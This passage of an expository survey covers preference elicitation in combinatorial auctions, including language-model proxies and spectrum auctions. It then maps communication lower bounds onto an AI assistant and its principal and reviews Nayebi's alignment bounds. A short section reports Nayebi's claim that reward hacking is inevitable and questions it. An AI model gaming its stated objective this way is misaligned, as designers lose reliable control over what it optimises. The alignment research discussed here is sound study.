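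An earlier method, which keeps explicit probabilities for the bidders' values, did slightly better in every market, with 71.3% to 98.4%, and usually needed fewer rounds. Neither method could have done much better, because in some of the auctions no item prices support an efficient allocation. The network's clear advantage was computing time, as it chose its prices in 5 to 35 milliseconds per auction, while the earlier method took roughly 300 to 900 times as long.

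These auctions hardly test how much bidders must communicate. Every bidder is single-minded, and the auctioneer knows from the start which bundle each one wants, so each bidder's only private information is the value of that bundle. Ten value queries, one per bidder, would reveal all the values. The auctioneer could then calculate the efficient allocation, even where no item prices support it.

### Language models as proxies

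The learned auctions start with no information about what bidders usually want. A language model adds general knowledge and can also process answers in ordinary words. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as the proxies that question the bidders in Lahaie and Parkes's auction.

Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini both to simulate 27 people and to run the proxies. The people took part in nine auctions of three people each. The three scenarios had six items each: tablets, earphones and digital pencils; jams and chutneys; and scooters and bicycles. For each person, the model wrote a description of their tastes and reason for buying, with dollar values for some bundles and an explanation of how the person would judge the others. From this description, it worked out a value for each of the 64 bundles (counting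 the empty one), subject to free disposal.

The table shows how many exchanges between each person and their proxy it took to reach 75% of the greatest welfare.

| Proxy | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Classical proxy, without a language model | About 10 |
| Language model chooses the value and demand queries | About 10 |
| Language model also estimates the values of all other bundles | 4 |
| The same, after one opening question in plain language | 2 |

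Letting the language model choose the questions made almost no difference. The gain came from estimating values that nobody had stated, which the proxy multiplied by 0.75 to avoid overbidding. In the terms of the earlier theorems, the model supplied a prior. It could estimate what someone who wants a digital pencil would pay for a tablet, so questions were needed only for values it could not estimate.

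A proxy that relies on guesses may never reach the efficient allocation. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that uses the language model for the first ten iterations, then switches to the classical method and gradually reduces the weight of the guesses. It improved quickly at first and eventually reached the efficient allocation. When learning one person's whole valuation, the hybrid was more accurate than the classical proxy for the first 50 exchanges. But it needed about ten more exchanges than the classical proxy to get every value exactly right, because some of the language model's questions were poorly chosen.

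The opening question reduces the number of exchanges more than the number of bits. A simulated digital artist called Cecilia was asked what electronics she wanted and what her highest bid was. She replied that she mainly wanted the Apple Pencil Pro, for at most $120, and would consider bundles with an iPad if they helped her art. Her sentence has 187 characters, or about 1,500 bits without compression, whereas a whole-dollar value up to $1,023 takes 10 bits. One such sentence may well be less work for a person than several separate valuations, but the experiment could not measure this because its simulated bidders do not get tired.

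The small number of items and the predictable valuations are stronger reasons for caution about the speed. Six items form only 63 non-empty bundles, which a person could value in an afternoon, so the difficulty of having too many bundles to value hardly arises. The simulated people's valuations are also unusually easy for a language model to guess. In Cecilia's description, an iPad Air is worth $600, the pencil $120 and the two together $720, with an explicit reference to market prices. The two items are described as complementary, but their combined value is just the sum of their separate values.

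The same model that makes the proxy's guesses also fills in any values that the description leaves open. Huang and colleagues checked that Google's gemini-1.5-flash derived similar values from the same descriptions. This shows that the descriptions are clear enough for different models to agree on, but not that real people's tastes are as easy to infer. On the other hand, gpt-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so a better proxy might need fewer exchanges.

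### One description instead of many questions

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, went further and asked for a single piece of text. They study course allocation, in which a university assigns each student a bundle of courses and no money changes hands. Some business schools ask students to enter values for courses and pairs of courses in an online form, where students make mistakes. The simulation reproduces the frequency and size of such mistakes observed in a laboratory study.

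In the proposed system, the student also writes a paragraph, which might say that two courses go well together or that laboratory sections should be in the morning. A language model reads it and answers questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. A neural network, fitted first to the form and then to these answers, predicts the student's value for every possible schedule. The language model answered more than 71% of the comparisons correctly, and Soumalias and colleagues fitted the network with a method that tolerates wrong answers as long as most are right.

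Adding one paragraph per student raised the value of the assigned schedule by 19.3% over using the form alone, and 74% of the simulated students preferred their new schedule. An earlier system that asked students to answer 20 comparisons themselves raised it by 14.2% in the same simulation. A numerical simulator, rather than a language model, generated the students' preferences. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, then used those numbers to write each paragraph without including them in the text.

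That makes the test harder than Huang and colleagues' in one respect, because the proxy must recover tastes that did not come from a language model. But the paragraph's writer had the student's complete list of values and conveyed it faithfully, which a real student may not manage. Every course also had unlimited seats, so each student could have any five courses. The experiment therefore measures how well the system learns one person's preferences without the competition that makes an auction difficult.

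### Why good averages do not contradict the theorems

In the multi-region auction, ten bidders answered 100 questions each and reached 95% of the maximum possible welfare. If every price or value takes 32 bits and every quantity takes two, the questions and answers total about 80 kilobytes. Nisan and Segal's theorem implies that any protocol that guarantees more than half of the maximum welfare for 98 items needs about 2.5 × 10^28 bits in the worst case. The two figures are compatible because a spectrum simulator may never produce the valuations on which a shorter protocol does badly.

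The simulator is very unlikely to produce a valuation from the hard family, which assigns an independent 0 or 1 to every bundle of 49 licences and so has no short description. The simulator's bidders follow formulas based on regions, frequencies and numbers of licences. In the global synergy model, licences interact only in pairs, so 171 numbers determine a bidder's values for all 262,143 bundles. Soumalias and colleagues ran their main experiments on the auctions that the simulator generates from the starting numbers 101 to 200. Seven bits are therefore enough to identify one of those auctions, including every bidder's complete valuation, to anyone with the same simulator. The learned auctions do not use this shortcut, but it shows how little information the valuations contain.

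A fitted model works because answers about some bundles are evidence about others. In the spectrum simulations, even very crude models captured enough of this evidence. With an additive model, Brero and colleagues' auction still reached 99.7% in the global synergy model, 98.3% in the local one and 93.9% in the multi-region one. On a valuation from the hard family, answers about 100 bundles would provide no information about the rest, so the model's predictions for those would only be guesses.

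Hudson and Sandholm's generator lies between these extremes. Its values obey free disposal but otherwise follow no formula, and their auctioneer asked 361 questions for ten items. The comparison is inexact because their auctioneer had to prove that its allocation was the best, but it suggests that the low question counts in the later experiments depend heavily on structure in the bidders' values.

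The auctioneer also knew part of that structure before asking the first question. Soumalias and colleagues tuned their neural networks separately for each type of bidder in each model, using other auctions from the same generator. Paul Tosta and colleagues trained each network on eight million simulated rounds from the market in which they later tested it. A government that sells a band of spectrum once a decade has no comparable data on earlier bidders. It would have to tune its method on simulated bidders, and the results would depend on how closely they resemble the actual ones.

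Nobody has been able to check that resemblance directly. Hudson and Sandholm pointed out in 2002 that data from real combinatorial auctions were not public and, even if released, would contain only the bids that companies chose to make. Without the companies' values for all the other bundles, one cannot calculate how much welfare a real auction failed to achieve.

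## How people and real auctions cope with too many bundles

When there are many bundles, human bidders usually pick out a few that look promising and make nearly all their offers on those. If a bidder never bids on the bundle they would receive in the best allocation, the auction cannot reach that allocation. Economists can measure the resulting loss in laboratory experiments, where they set each subject's value for every bundle, but in a real auction they see only the bids.

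### Bidders who settle on a few bundles

Most early experiments involved ten items or fewer. Economists later ran larger ones comparing three formats that governments had used or considered for spectrum auctions. One was a single-phase version of the combinatorial clock auction. In another, called hierarchical package bidding, the seller decides in advance which bundles bidders may bid for. The third calculates item prices from the current bids. How the subjects narrowed down their options affected efficiency more than the auction format or their bidding strategies did. Most subjects selected a few bundles early in the auction. Selecting few bundles does not necessarily mean selecting bad ones, and the clock auction achieved high efficiency in every experiment.

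The outcome depends largely on whether the list includes the bundles that bidders would receive in an efficient allocation. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2010), in *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding*, call these bundles efficiency-relevant. They showed that an ascending auction ends efficiently if bidders compete hard for them and losing bidders bid up to their limits. In the three-licence auction from the first section, only two of the fourteen bundle values are for such bundles, bidder 1's for AB and bidder 2's for C. But neither bidder can identify its own relevant bundle without knowing something about the other's values.

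Kagel and colleagues expected their subjects to make only a few significant bids, and the experiments confirmed this. Simulations with automated bidders predicted which environments would produce better results, but the predictions had systematic errors because people select bundles differently from the automated bidders. In some cases, people reached efficient outcomes where the simulator predicted inefficient ones. Later experiments, in which a large bidder had fixed costs, produced the opposite error. When the best allocation divided the items between the large bidder and at least one smaller rival, people typically missed it, even when the simulator found it.

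A fixed cost can make a partial bundle easy to overlook. Suppose a phone company would earn 10 in each of four regions but must first spend 15 on developing a handset. All four regions are worth 25 to it, and any three are worth 15. If a local firm would pay 12 for one of the regions, the best allocation gives the other three to the phone company, for a total welfare of 27. If the phone company bids only on all four regions, it will win them, and welfare will be 25.

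*Efficiency and Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions and the Impact of Side Constraints* (Ziegler, 2012) uses simulated bidders to test the effect of such habits in larger auctions. Some of the simulated bidders could submit at most ten bids per round. Ziegler compared the ordinary clock auction with a modified version that is fully efficient if bidders bid on every bundle they value in every round. When each bidder was interested in at most 129 bundles, the modified version reached more than 98% of the maximum possible welfare despite the limit on bids, significantly more than the ordinary version. With 443 or 32,767 bundles, the advantage disappeared.

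Average efficiency was still above 92% in the model with fifteen items and 32,767 bundles. The value model probably contributed to this. It imitates a real estate sale in which neighbouring plots are worth more together, so bidders can guess which bundles are worth considering. Ziegler warned that the high efficiency seen in laboratories might not carry over to auctions with more than ten items.

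Letting bidders say more may not help them either. Another set of laboratory spectrum auctions varied the payment rule and the bid language, which is the set of bids that bidders can express. A simple language substantially increased efficiency, and simple payments substantially increased revenue. The two-phase combinatorial clock auction, which combined a complex language with complex payments, had the lowest efficiency and revenue. A fully expressive language lets bidders describe any valuation, but this is of little use to those who will describe only a few bundles.

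### Values that no experimenter assigned

Subjects in these experiments received their values from the experimenter, but real bidders have to work out their own and may get them wrong. In *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2022) tested whether 132 business students at the Wharton School could accurately report their real preferences over courses.

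A choice of 25 courses gives 53,130 possible five-course schedules, before allowing for timetable clashes. The students scored individual courses instead of whole schedules, and could adjust the total for pairs that went especially well or badly together. A new mechanism used these reports to assign schedules. It gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money, looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats, and assigns each student the highest-scoring schedule they can afford.

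Budish and Kessler could not check the reports against students' true values, so they asked the students to choose between pairs of complete schedules. The choices agreed with the reports in about 84% of the comparisons. In other comparisons, each student chose between a schedule from the new mechanism and one from the existing system, in which students bid points for courses. Students tended to prefer the new schedules, and fewer of them envied another student's schedule under the new mechanism. The reports were accurate enough for the new mechanism to outperform the old one, but mistakes in them still made its results meaningfully worse. The experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the mechanism.

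Students found it harder to say how strongly they preferred one course to another than to rank the courses. This matters because a correct ranking of courses can still produce the wrong ranking of schedules. Suppose a student gives four courses scores of 90, 70, 50 and 20. The two middle courses total 120, so they rank above the first and last, which total 110. If the last course should have had a score of 35, the order of the four courses stays the same, but the first and last total 125 and should rank above the middle two.

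The 84% measures consistency, and the students' choices may themselves contain mistakes. A student comparing two five-course schedules may focus on one attractive course and overlook an early start. But choosing between complete schedules doesn't require students to turn their tastes into numbers, so their choices are a useful check on a form that does.

### What spectrum bids reveal

Governments have used the two-phase combinatorial clock auction in countries including Australia, Austria, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. Regulators published the companies' bids after the British 4G auction of 2013 and the Canadian 700 MHz auction of 2014. In *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions*, Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff (2015) used these bids to test whether companies had asked for their most profitable bundle in each round of the first phase,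 and found significant deviations.

Such a test doesn't require knowing anybody's values, because some sets of choices are inconsistent with every possible valuation. Suppose a company buys licence B when A costs 4 and B costs 6. If it is maximising its surplus, B must be worth at least 2 more to it than A. If it later buys A when the prices are reversed, A must be worth at least 2 more than B. No valuation satisfies both conditions. Kroemer and colleagues adapted an index that economists use to measure how far a set of choices is from being consistent with a single valuation.

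To stop companies from hiding their real demand until the end, the auction's activity rule limits their later bids according to their earlier choices. An inconsistent choice can therefore hurt a company for the rest of the auction. Suppose a company values A at 6 and AB at 12. When each licence costs 4, the pair would give it a surplus of 4, but it cautiously asks for A alone, which gives it 2. In a simplified version of the rule, its later bid for AB can exceed its bid for A by at most 4, the price of B in that round. If it bids 6 for A, it can bid no more than 10 for the pair, so a rival who values the pair at 11 can win it. To bid its full value of 12 for AB, the company would have to bid at least 8 for A, which is worth only 6 to it.

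Missing bids affect payments as well as allocations, because these auctions use payment rules related to the VCG mechanism. In the three-licence auction, bidder 1's VCG payment of 3 depends on bidder 2's value for the full set. If bidder 2 bids only on C because it expects to win nothing else, the allocation stays the same but bidder 1 pays nothing. A low price in a real auction may therefore reflect missing bids as well as weak demand.

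Companies may also leave bids out on purpose. Auction designers promised that companies could bid honestly in the first phase and then state their values for a handful of relevant bundles. *Strategic Complexities in the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, which draws on experience of advising bidders, gives examples in which this approach costs a company money. Overstating or understating demand in the first phase can be more profitable, depending on what rivals do. A strange sequence of bids may come from a tactic, a budget limit or a revised business plan as easily as from confusion, and the published record does not show which.

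When a firm doesn't bid on a bundle, the bundle may be worthless to it, or the firm may never have considered it. Economists therefore have to make assumptions about how firms bid in order to estimate lost welfare. One such analysis of the Chilean school-meals auctions, where firms submit thousands of bids for combinations of districts, estimated an efficiency of about 98%. This estimate depends on the assumed relation between the firms' bids and their costs.

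### Giving bidders less to say

Sellers can reduce the number of bundles before the auction starts, for example by grouping similar items and letting bidders name quantities. The 29 licences in the simulated British auctions form 536,870,911 non-empty bundles but belong to only three types. A bidder that cares only about how many licences it gets of each type needs to distinguish at most 1,209 bundles.

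Grouping helps much less when licences cover many regions. The 98 licences in the simulated Canadian auction form about 3 × 10^29 bundles, and grouping the licences into 42 types still leaves up to 6 × 10^21. Grouping also assumes that licences of the same type are interchangeable, which may be false for a company that already owns neighbouring frequencies. Spectrum sellers often assign specific frequencies in a separate stage after the main auction.

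Another approach is for the seller to choose the bundles, as in hierarchical package bidding. According to *Hierarchical Package Bidding*, by Jacob, Scheffel and colleagues, this was the first combinatorial format that the US Federal Communications Commission used to sell spectrum, after more than 14 years of discussion. The bundles form a tree, with single licences at the bottom, regional bundles above them and perhaps a national bundle at the top. The seller can easily find the winning bids by starting at the bottom and comparing the best offer for each bundle with the best total for its parts.

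Suppose the three-licence auction allows bids on A, B, C, AB and ABC. Bidder 1's offer of 10 for AB beats bidder 2's offers of 4 each for A and B. Adding bidder 2's offer of 3 for C gives 13, which beats bidder 1's offer of 11 for ABC, so two comparisons are enough to determine the winners. But if the seller had chosen BC as the intermediate bundle, bidder 1 could not bid on AB and would have to either pay for a third licence it barely wants or bid on A and B separately and risk winning only one.

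The format also allows OR bids, which means that any number of a bidder's offers can win at once as long as they do not overlap. Bidder 2 values A, B and C at 4, 4 and 3 separately but at only 6 together. If it bid these values on all three items and met no competition, it would have to pay 11 for the set. XOR bids remove this risk because at most one of a bidder's offers can win, but a bidder may then have to list every combination it would accept.

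Goeree and Holt, in *Hierarchical package bidding*, added a pricing rule to the tree and compared the result with two leading alternatives in the laboratory. The prices help bidders on small bundles see how much more they must offer together to beat a bid on a large one. These experiments influenced the Commission's choice of format. Other economists repeated some of them and got similar overall results. They also found that hierarchical bidding performed about as well as the clock auction even where bidders' preferences made a good hierarchy hard to design, although the clock auction had advantages when the seller's hierarchy fitted those preferences badly.

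A clock auction does not restrict the bundles in this way. Its item prices may not support the efficient allocation, but Ziegler points out that the winners need not pay them. The seller can choose the best combination of bids from all rounds. The prices then serve mainly to draw out useful bids. This fails if, at every price, a bidder prefers some other bundle to the one it would get in the efficient allocation, like the bidder in the previous section who never asked for nine licences.

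Some auctions allow bids on any bundle but limit the number of bids. European day-ahead electricity auctions do this. Participants in these auctions buy and sell power for each hour of the next day, and a factory that needs power for any four of the 24 hours would have to submit 10,626 XOR bids to list every possibility. Hübner and Hug (2026) explain in *Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions* that auctioneers limit the number of bids to keep the computation manageable, and that this limit can reduce both the participants' surplus and total welfare.

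Hübner and Hug propose algorithms that choose which bids to submit. Because electricity prices are often fairly predictable, the algorithms can focus a participant's bids on bundles that are likely to be profitable. The factory could leave out the hours when power is usually expensive. Spectrum bidders have much less price information, because comparable auctions are rare.

Finally, a bidder can describe its values with a formula, which saves effort only if the type of formula suits those values. Bidder 1 in the three-licence auction could state 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, plus a bonus of 6 for having both A and B. These four numbers give its value for all seven bundles. The same type of formula would not help bidder 2, because it would need a correction for every pair and another for the full set. But bidder 2 values a bundle at the value of its best licence plus 1 for each additional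 licence, and a formula of that type also takes four numbers.

| Remedy | What the bidder states | What it assumes about values | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping items | Quantities of each type | Items of one type are interchangeable | A bidder needs a particular item |
| Fixed hierarchy | Offers for the seller's bundles | The seller knows which items belong together | A bidder's best bundle cuts across the hierarchy |
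| Clock price per item | Its favourite bundle in each round | Every bundle that matters is a favourite at some prices | A bidder never asks for the bundle it should get |
| Limit on bids | Offers for a few bundles of its choice | The bidder can guess which bundles matter | The chosen bundles conflict with other bidders' |
| Simple bid language | The numbers in a formula | Values follow the formula | The formula omits an important interaction |

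Better feedback can also help bidders choose among the bundles that remain. Ziegler studied two kinds of price for this purpose. A bundle's winning level is the amount a bidder would have to offer to win it immediately, given the other bids. Its deadness level is the amount below which an offer can never win, whatever other bidders do later. Suppose one bidder has offered 12 for AB and another has offered 8 for A. An offer for B must exceed 4 to win now, because it must be combined with the offer for A to beat 12. An offer of 3 is still alive, because the bidder on A may raise its offer. But any new offer for AB below 12 is dead. A bidder who knows both levels can avoid hopeless bids without giving up on those that might win later.

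### The effort behind an answer

The length of a bidder's answer is a poor measure of the work needed to produce it. At 32 bits per value, the answers to 500 value queries take up two kilobytes, but a company's analysts need more than twelve 40-hour weeks to produce them if each one takes an hour. A demand query can take even more work if the bidder compares every bundle before replying. In the laboratory auctions, the subjects who picked a few bundles early avoided most of those comparisons but risked overlooking a better choice.

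Some auction formats shift work from the seller to the bidders. In PAUSE, bidders combine their own offers with those of others into proposals for the whole allocation, and the seller only has to check the proposals. Ziegler showed that finding a good proposal is NP-hard. In simulations, the time bidders needed depended on how many items they were interested in.

The effort also depends on the type of question, which a count of bits does not capture. Hudson and Sandholm assumed in their simulations that comparing two bundles takes a tenth as much effort as valuing one. The Wharton students' difficulty with numerical scores suggests that comparisons are easier for people, but does not show how much easier. Comparing two similar schedules might well take longer than roughly estimating the value of one.

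A bidder's total effort does not grow steadily with the number of questions. A phone company may spend months modeling its costs and customers, after which a computer can value any number of bundles in seconds. Most of the work is then done before the first question, so asking fewer questions saves very little. A person with no such model has to think about each bundle afresh, so every question the auctioneer avoids saves real work, even if the answer would have been a single word.

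## What the theorems say about an assistant and its principal

An AI assistant that can act in many ways for a principal, the person whose values count, chooses among combinations of actions, much as an auctioneer chooses among divisions of items. A principal who can survey all the options and knows everything that matters about them has almost nothing to communicate, because naming the best of *K* options takes about log₂ *K* bits and doesn't require reporting any values. Thirty possible actions form more than a billion combinations, but the principal can name any combination with 30 bits, one for each action. If the assistant already knew the principal's values, the principal would not need to send any bits.

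The lower bounds apply only when each side holds part of the information, which is common when people delegate. A company's owner may know what each project would be worth to the business, while the assistant, who has gathered the quotes, knows what each project would cost. Neither can find the best plan alone, even though both are honest and want the same thing.

### The assistant as a second bidder

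The argument below is derived from Nisan and Segal's published propositions, but it is not in their paper, and they did not write about assistants.

Let *M* be the set of *m* possible actions. Carrying out a set of actions *S* has value *v*(*S*) to the principal and cost *c*(*S*). Only the principal knows *v*, and only the assistant knows *c*. Doing nothing has value and cost 0, and adding an action never lowers either. The principal and assistant want the plan *S* with the greatest net value, *v*(*S*) − *c*(*S*).

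For every set *T*, define

*w*(*T*) = *c*(*M*) − *c*(*M*\\*T*).

This is how much the assistant saves by leaving out *T* instead of carrying out every action. Leaving out nothing saves nothing, and leaving out more actions saves at least as much, so *w* meets the same conditions as a bidder's valuation. If the assistant carries out *S* and leaves out the rest, then

*v*(*S*) + *w*(*M*\\*S*) = *v*(*S*) − *c*(*S*) + *c*(*M*).

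The last term is the same for every plan, so the plan with the greatest net value also maximises the left-hand side, which is the welfare of an auction in which the principal wins *S* and the assistant wins the remaining actions. The reverse also works, since *c*(*S*) = *w*(*M*) − *w*(*M*\\*S*) turns any valuation into a cost function. Finding the best plan is therefore the same problem as finding an efficient allocation between two bidders.

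To restate the three-licence auction from the first section in these terms, let bidder 1 be the owner and bidder 2's valuation be *w*. Licence A stands for translating the company's website into Spanish, B for hiring Spanish-speaking support staff and C for redesigning the logo. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the owner | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
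| Cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Net value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The best plan is AB, with a net value of 7. Adding the total cost of the three projects, 6, gives 13, the welfare of the efficient allocation in the auction.

Because the two problems are the same, the lower bound also applies here: in the worst case, the principal and the assistant must exchange at least 2^*m* − 1 numbers to be sure of finding the best plan. The hard cases in the auction paired each valuation with its dual, and *w* is the dual of *v* exactly when *c* = *v*. Every plan's cost then equals its value, so all plans, including doing nothing, are equally good. The two sides need the numbers to distinguish this case from the many similar ones in which a single plan is slightly better than the rest.

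### When every mistake forfeits the whole gain

Even if a principal does not care about such small differences, approximation may still be hard, because the 0/1 valuations that made it hard in auctions have a counterpart here. Suppose every plan is worth 0 or 1 and costs 0 or 1. The best net value is 1 if some plan is worth 1 and costs nothing, and 0 otherwise. A protocol that guarantees any positive share of the best net value, even 1%, must find such a plan whenever one exists.

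Suppose *v* and *v′* are different value functions, and the conversation produces the same record when values and costs are both *v* as when they are both *v′*. As in the auction proofs, the record must then also be the same when values are *v* and costs are *v′*, and when values are *v′* and costs are *v*, so all four cases lead to the same plan *S*.

Since the two functions differ, some plan is worth 1 under one of them, say *v*, and 0 under the other, *v′*. With values *v* and costs *v′*, this plan has a net value of 1, so *S* must also have a net value of 1, which means *v*(*S*) = 1 and *v′*(*S*) = 0. But with values *v′* and costs *v*, *S* has a net value of −1, which is worse than doing nothing. The protocol therefore needs a different record for every value function. Plans with exactly half the actions can each be worth 0 or 1 independently, so the protocol needs at least C(*m*, *m*/2)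 bits. For thirty actions, that is about 155 million bits, or 19 megabytes.

In the auction, this bound applied only to shares above one half, because selling everything as one bundle always secures half of the maximum welfare. The equivalent rule here is to carry out either every action or none, which may yield no net value. In the three-project example, doing nothing corresponds to a welfare of 6 out of 13, or 46%, but leaves the owner with no gain. The guaranteed shares for submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders likewise do not carry over to net value, because they are shares of a total that includes *c*(*M*), which the assistant can save by doing nothing.

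Allowing occasional errors does not make the problem much easier. The principal has a list of half-sized plans that are worth 1, the assistant has a list of those that cost nothing, and they are looking for a plan on both lists. This is the set disjointness problem, so the earlier bound for protocols that sometimes err applies here.

### What the record must contain

The theorem on supporting prices also has a counterpart. If a protocol always finds the best plan, anyone who reads the complete record can work out, for the chosen plan *S* and every alternative *T*, a number *p*(*T*) such that

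*v*(*T*) − *v*(*S*) ≤ *p*(*T*) ≤ *c*(*T*) − *c*(*S*).

The left-hand side is the extra value of switching to *T*, and the right-hand side is the extra cost. The record only has to establish a dividing line between the two amounts, not the exact amounts themselves.

When one plan is clearly best, a rough statement can supply this line for many alternatives at once. In the example, the owner could say that any plan without both A and B is worth at least 7 less than AB, and that adding C is worth at most 2. The assistant could reply that no plan saves more than 3 compared with AB, and that adding C costs at least 2. Together, these statements rule out all seven alternatives, including doing nothing, without giving any plan's exact value.

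In the hard case *c* = *v*, the inequality's lower and upper bounds on *p*(*T*) are equal. Each *p*(*T*) must then equal *v*(*T*) − *v*(*S*), so the record reveals the whole value function.

### Shifting the burden to the assistant

The bound counts messages in both directions, so it does not show that the assistant has to learn the principal's values. The assistant could instead list the cost of every plan, and the principal could name the best one. The assistant would then learn only which plan the principal prefers. Segal calls this protocol one-sided revelation, and it is the same one that nearly matched the lower bound for two bidders.

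No person can read the billion costs that a computer can transmit in seconds. Segal therefore suggests measuring each participant's burden, including the messages they send and those they have to observe. He also separates communication from the effort of working out one's own preferences.

Some of the evaluation can move to whichever side finds it easier. In Segal's example, firms and workers look for a stable matching, and at least one member of every possible pair has to evaluate the other. If only the firms find evaluation difficult, the workers can make the proposals, so that each firm considers only the workers who approach it. When every firm hires one worker and preferences are random, each firm evaluates a third of the workers on average. Similarly, an assistant that can evaluate plans easily could do most of the work, provided the missing information is about costs or other facts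 it can find out for itself.

### How the exponential disappears

The exponential growth comes entirely from treating each combination as a separate option. Nisan and Segal's general result covers any set of options, and the case *c* = *v* shows that choosing among *K* unrelated options, plus the option of doing nothing, requires communicating *K* numbers, or *K* bits if all values and costs are 0 or 1. Choosing among 1,000 hotels therefore requires 1,000 numbers, and doubling the number of hotels doubles that requirement. Limiting how many actions a plan may contain can greatly reduce the number of options.

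Structure on one side alone can have an even greater effect. If each action has its own cost and the costs add up, the assistant can send a list of *m* prices as a single demand query, and the principal can reply with the plan they want, however complicated their values are. If the principal's values add up instead, the principal can send *m* numbers and let the assistant choose the plan.

Diminishing returns help less. If each further action adds less value than the one before, but also less cost, as with economies of scale, then *c* = *v* is still possible and the full bound applies. The table gives the amounts for thirty actions.

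| What both sides know in advance | Numbers needed to find the best plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the form of values or costs | 1,073,741,823 |
| Diminishing returns and economies of scale | 1,073,741,823 |
| A plan contains at most three actions | 4,525 |
| Either values or costs add up | 30 |

When only the costs add up, the communication is short, but the principal still has to compare a billion plans.

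Prior knowledge can remove the need for long communication even if values have no simple form. An assistant that knows its principal is one of 1,024 types can identify the type with ten bits, however long each type's full valuation is. The language-model proxies in the simulated auctions relied on a looser form of such knowledge.

Allowing some error removes the bound of 2^*m* − 1 numbers to the extent that the bound comes from near-ties. The 0/1 cases remain hard because good plans are rare and nothing indicates where they are. If one plan in ten is both good enough for the principal and easy enough for the assistant, 44 random proposals will include such a plan with 99% probability, whether there are ten actions or a thousand.

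### Alignment as agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also applies communication complexity directly to AI alignment, which it treats as the task of bringing people and AI systems to agree about a set of objectives. It starts from Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if people begin with the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed how many messages it takes to come close to such agreement.

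Nayebi's model has *n* parties and *M* objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. (*M* is a number here, not the set of actions.) Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of *D* possible states, where a state might be a prompt and the actions that follow it. Each party starts with its own probabilities for the states and some private knowledge that rules states out. The parties announce the scores they expect, and each announcement may let the others rule out more states. They agree when any two parties' expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

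Earlier models of alignment include cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot helps a person while learning what that person wants, and debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. By Nayebi's account, researchers had proved upper bounds for both but no lower bounds. Nayebi proves both kinds, shown here without their constant factors:

| Kind of bound | Protocols it covers | Communication |
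|---|---|---|
| Lower | All | *M* *n*² log(1/ε) bits |
| Lower | A restricted class | *M* *n*² (*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Upper | One that Nayebi constructs | *M* *n*² *D* + *M*³*n*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

In the second row, ν measures how far apart the parties' initial probabilities are. In the restricted class of protocols, each bit changes the likelihoods by at most a fixed factor, and the parties first establish common probabilities by a particular method. The upper bound allows messages to be real numbers, but Nayebi shows that the same bound holds if each message gives a score only as high, medium or low.

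The general lower bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives and does not depend on the number of states. It becomes exponential only if there are exponentially many objectives, for instance a separate one for every state. Similarly, the communication required in the assistant's problem was linear in the number of unrelated options.

There is also a wide gap between the lower bound for any protocol and the upper bound for Nayebi's. With one person, one assistant, ten objectives, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, the general lower bound is 266 bits, which is too small to be a practical concern, while the second term of the upper bound is 512 billion messages. Nayebi describes the bounds as matching up to polynomial terms in *M*, *n*, ε and δ, and those terms account for nearly all of the gap in this example.

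### Limited computing power and rare hazards

Parties with limited computing power cannot calculate their expectations exactly, so Nayebi has them estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. For two parties who share the same initial probabilities, with one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, the resulting bound on the number of basic operations has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so it does not rule out a much faster one.

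Nayebi also proves a lower bound for all protocols that sample in this way. If the parties' beliefs differ by as little as *e*^(−*D*), they may need on the order of *e*^*D* samples to notice. Even in less extreme cases, a hazard that occurs once in a million prompts is unlikely to appear in a test of a thousand.

Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. That goes beyond the theorem, which concerns how many samples agreement requires, not how a trained system behaves. It is easier to defend Nayebi's practical advice that designers should test the situations where mistakes would do the most harm instead of trying to cover all situations evenly.

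Nayebi also recommends agreeing on fewer objectives, or revealing them gradually as they become relevant. A follow-up paper proposes a small set of objectives for corrigibility, meaning that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's forum post on the two papers, presents corrigibility as a safety target that avoids the barriers. A small set like this reduces *M* by leaving objectives out. It may help prevent certain harms, but it gives the assistant little guidance for choosing among the many plans that the set permits.

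### Agreeing without choosing well

Two parties can agree without having found the best action. Suppose a project will succeed only if two coin tosses match, and each party has seen one of the coins. Both expect a 50% chance of success, so they agree before communicating, even though their combined information would tell them the outcome. Nayebi notes that the framework can cover choices by using an objective that records whether an action is optimal. The same problem can still arise, since both parties may agree that an action has a 50% chance of being optimal.

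*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) measures this gap for decisions. In its version of the agreement protocol, the parties tell each other which action they currently expect to be best. They may exchange arbitrarily many bits even when the decision has low communication complexity. As that complexity rises, the share of the possible benefit that agreement secures falls exponentially. Bounds on the number of bits needed to reach agreement therefore do not show how much a principal must tell an assistant to get a good plan.

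### Contracts that leave terms open

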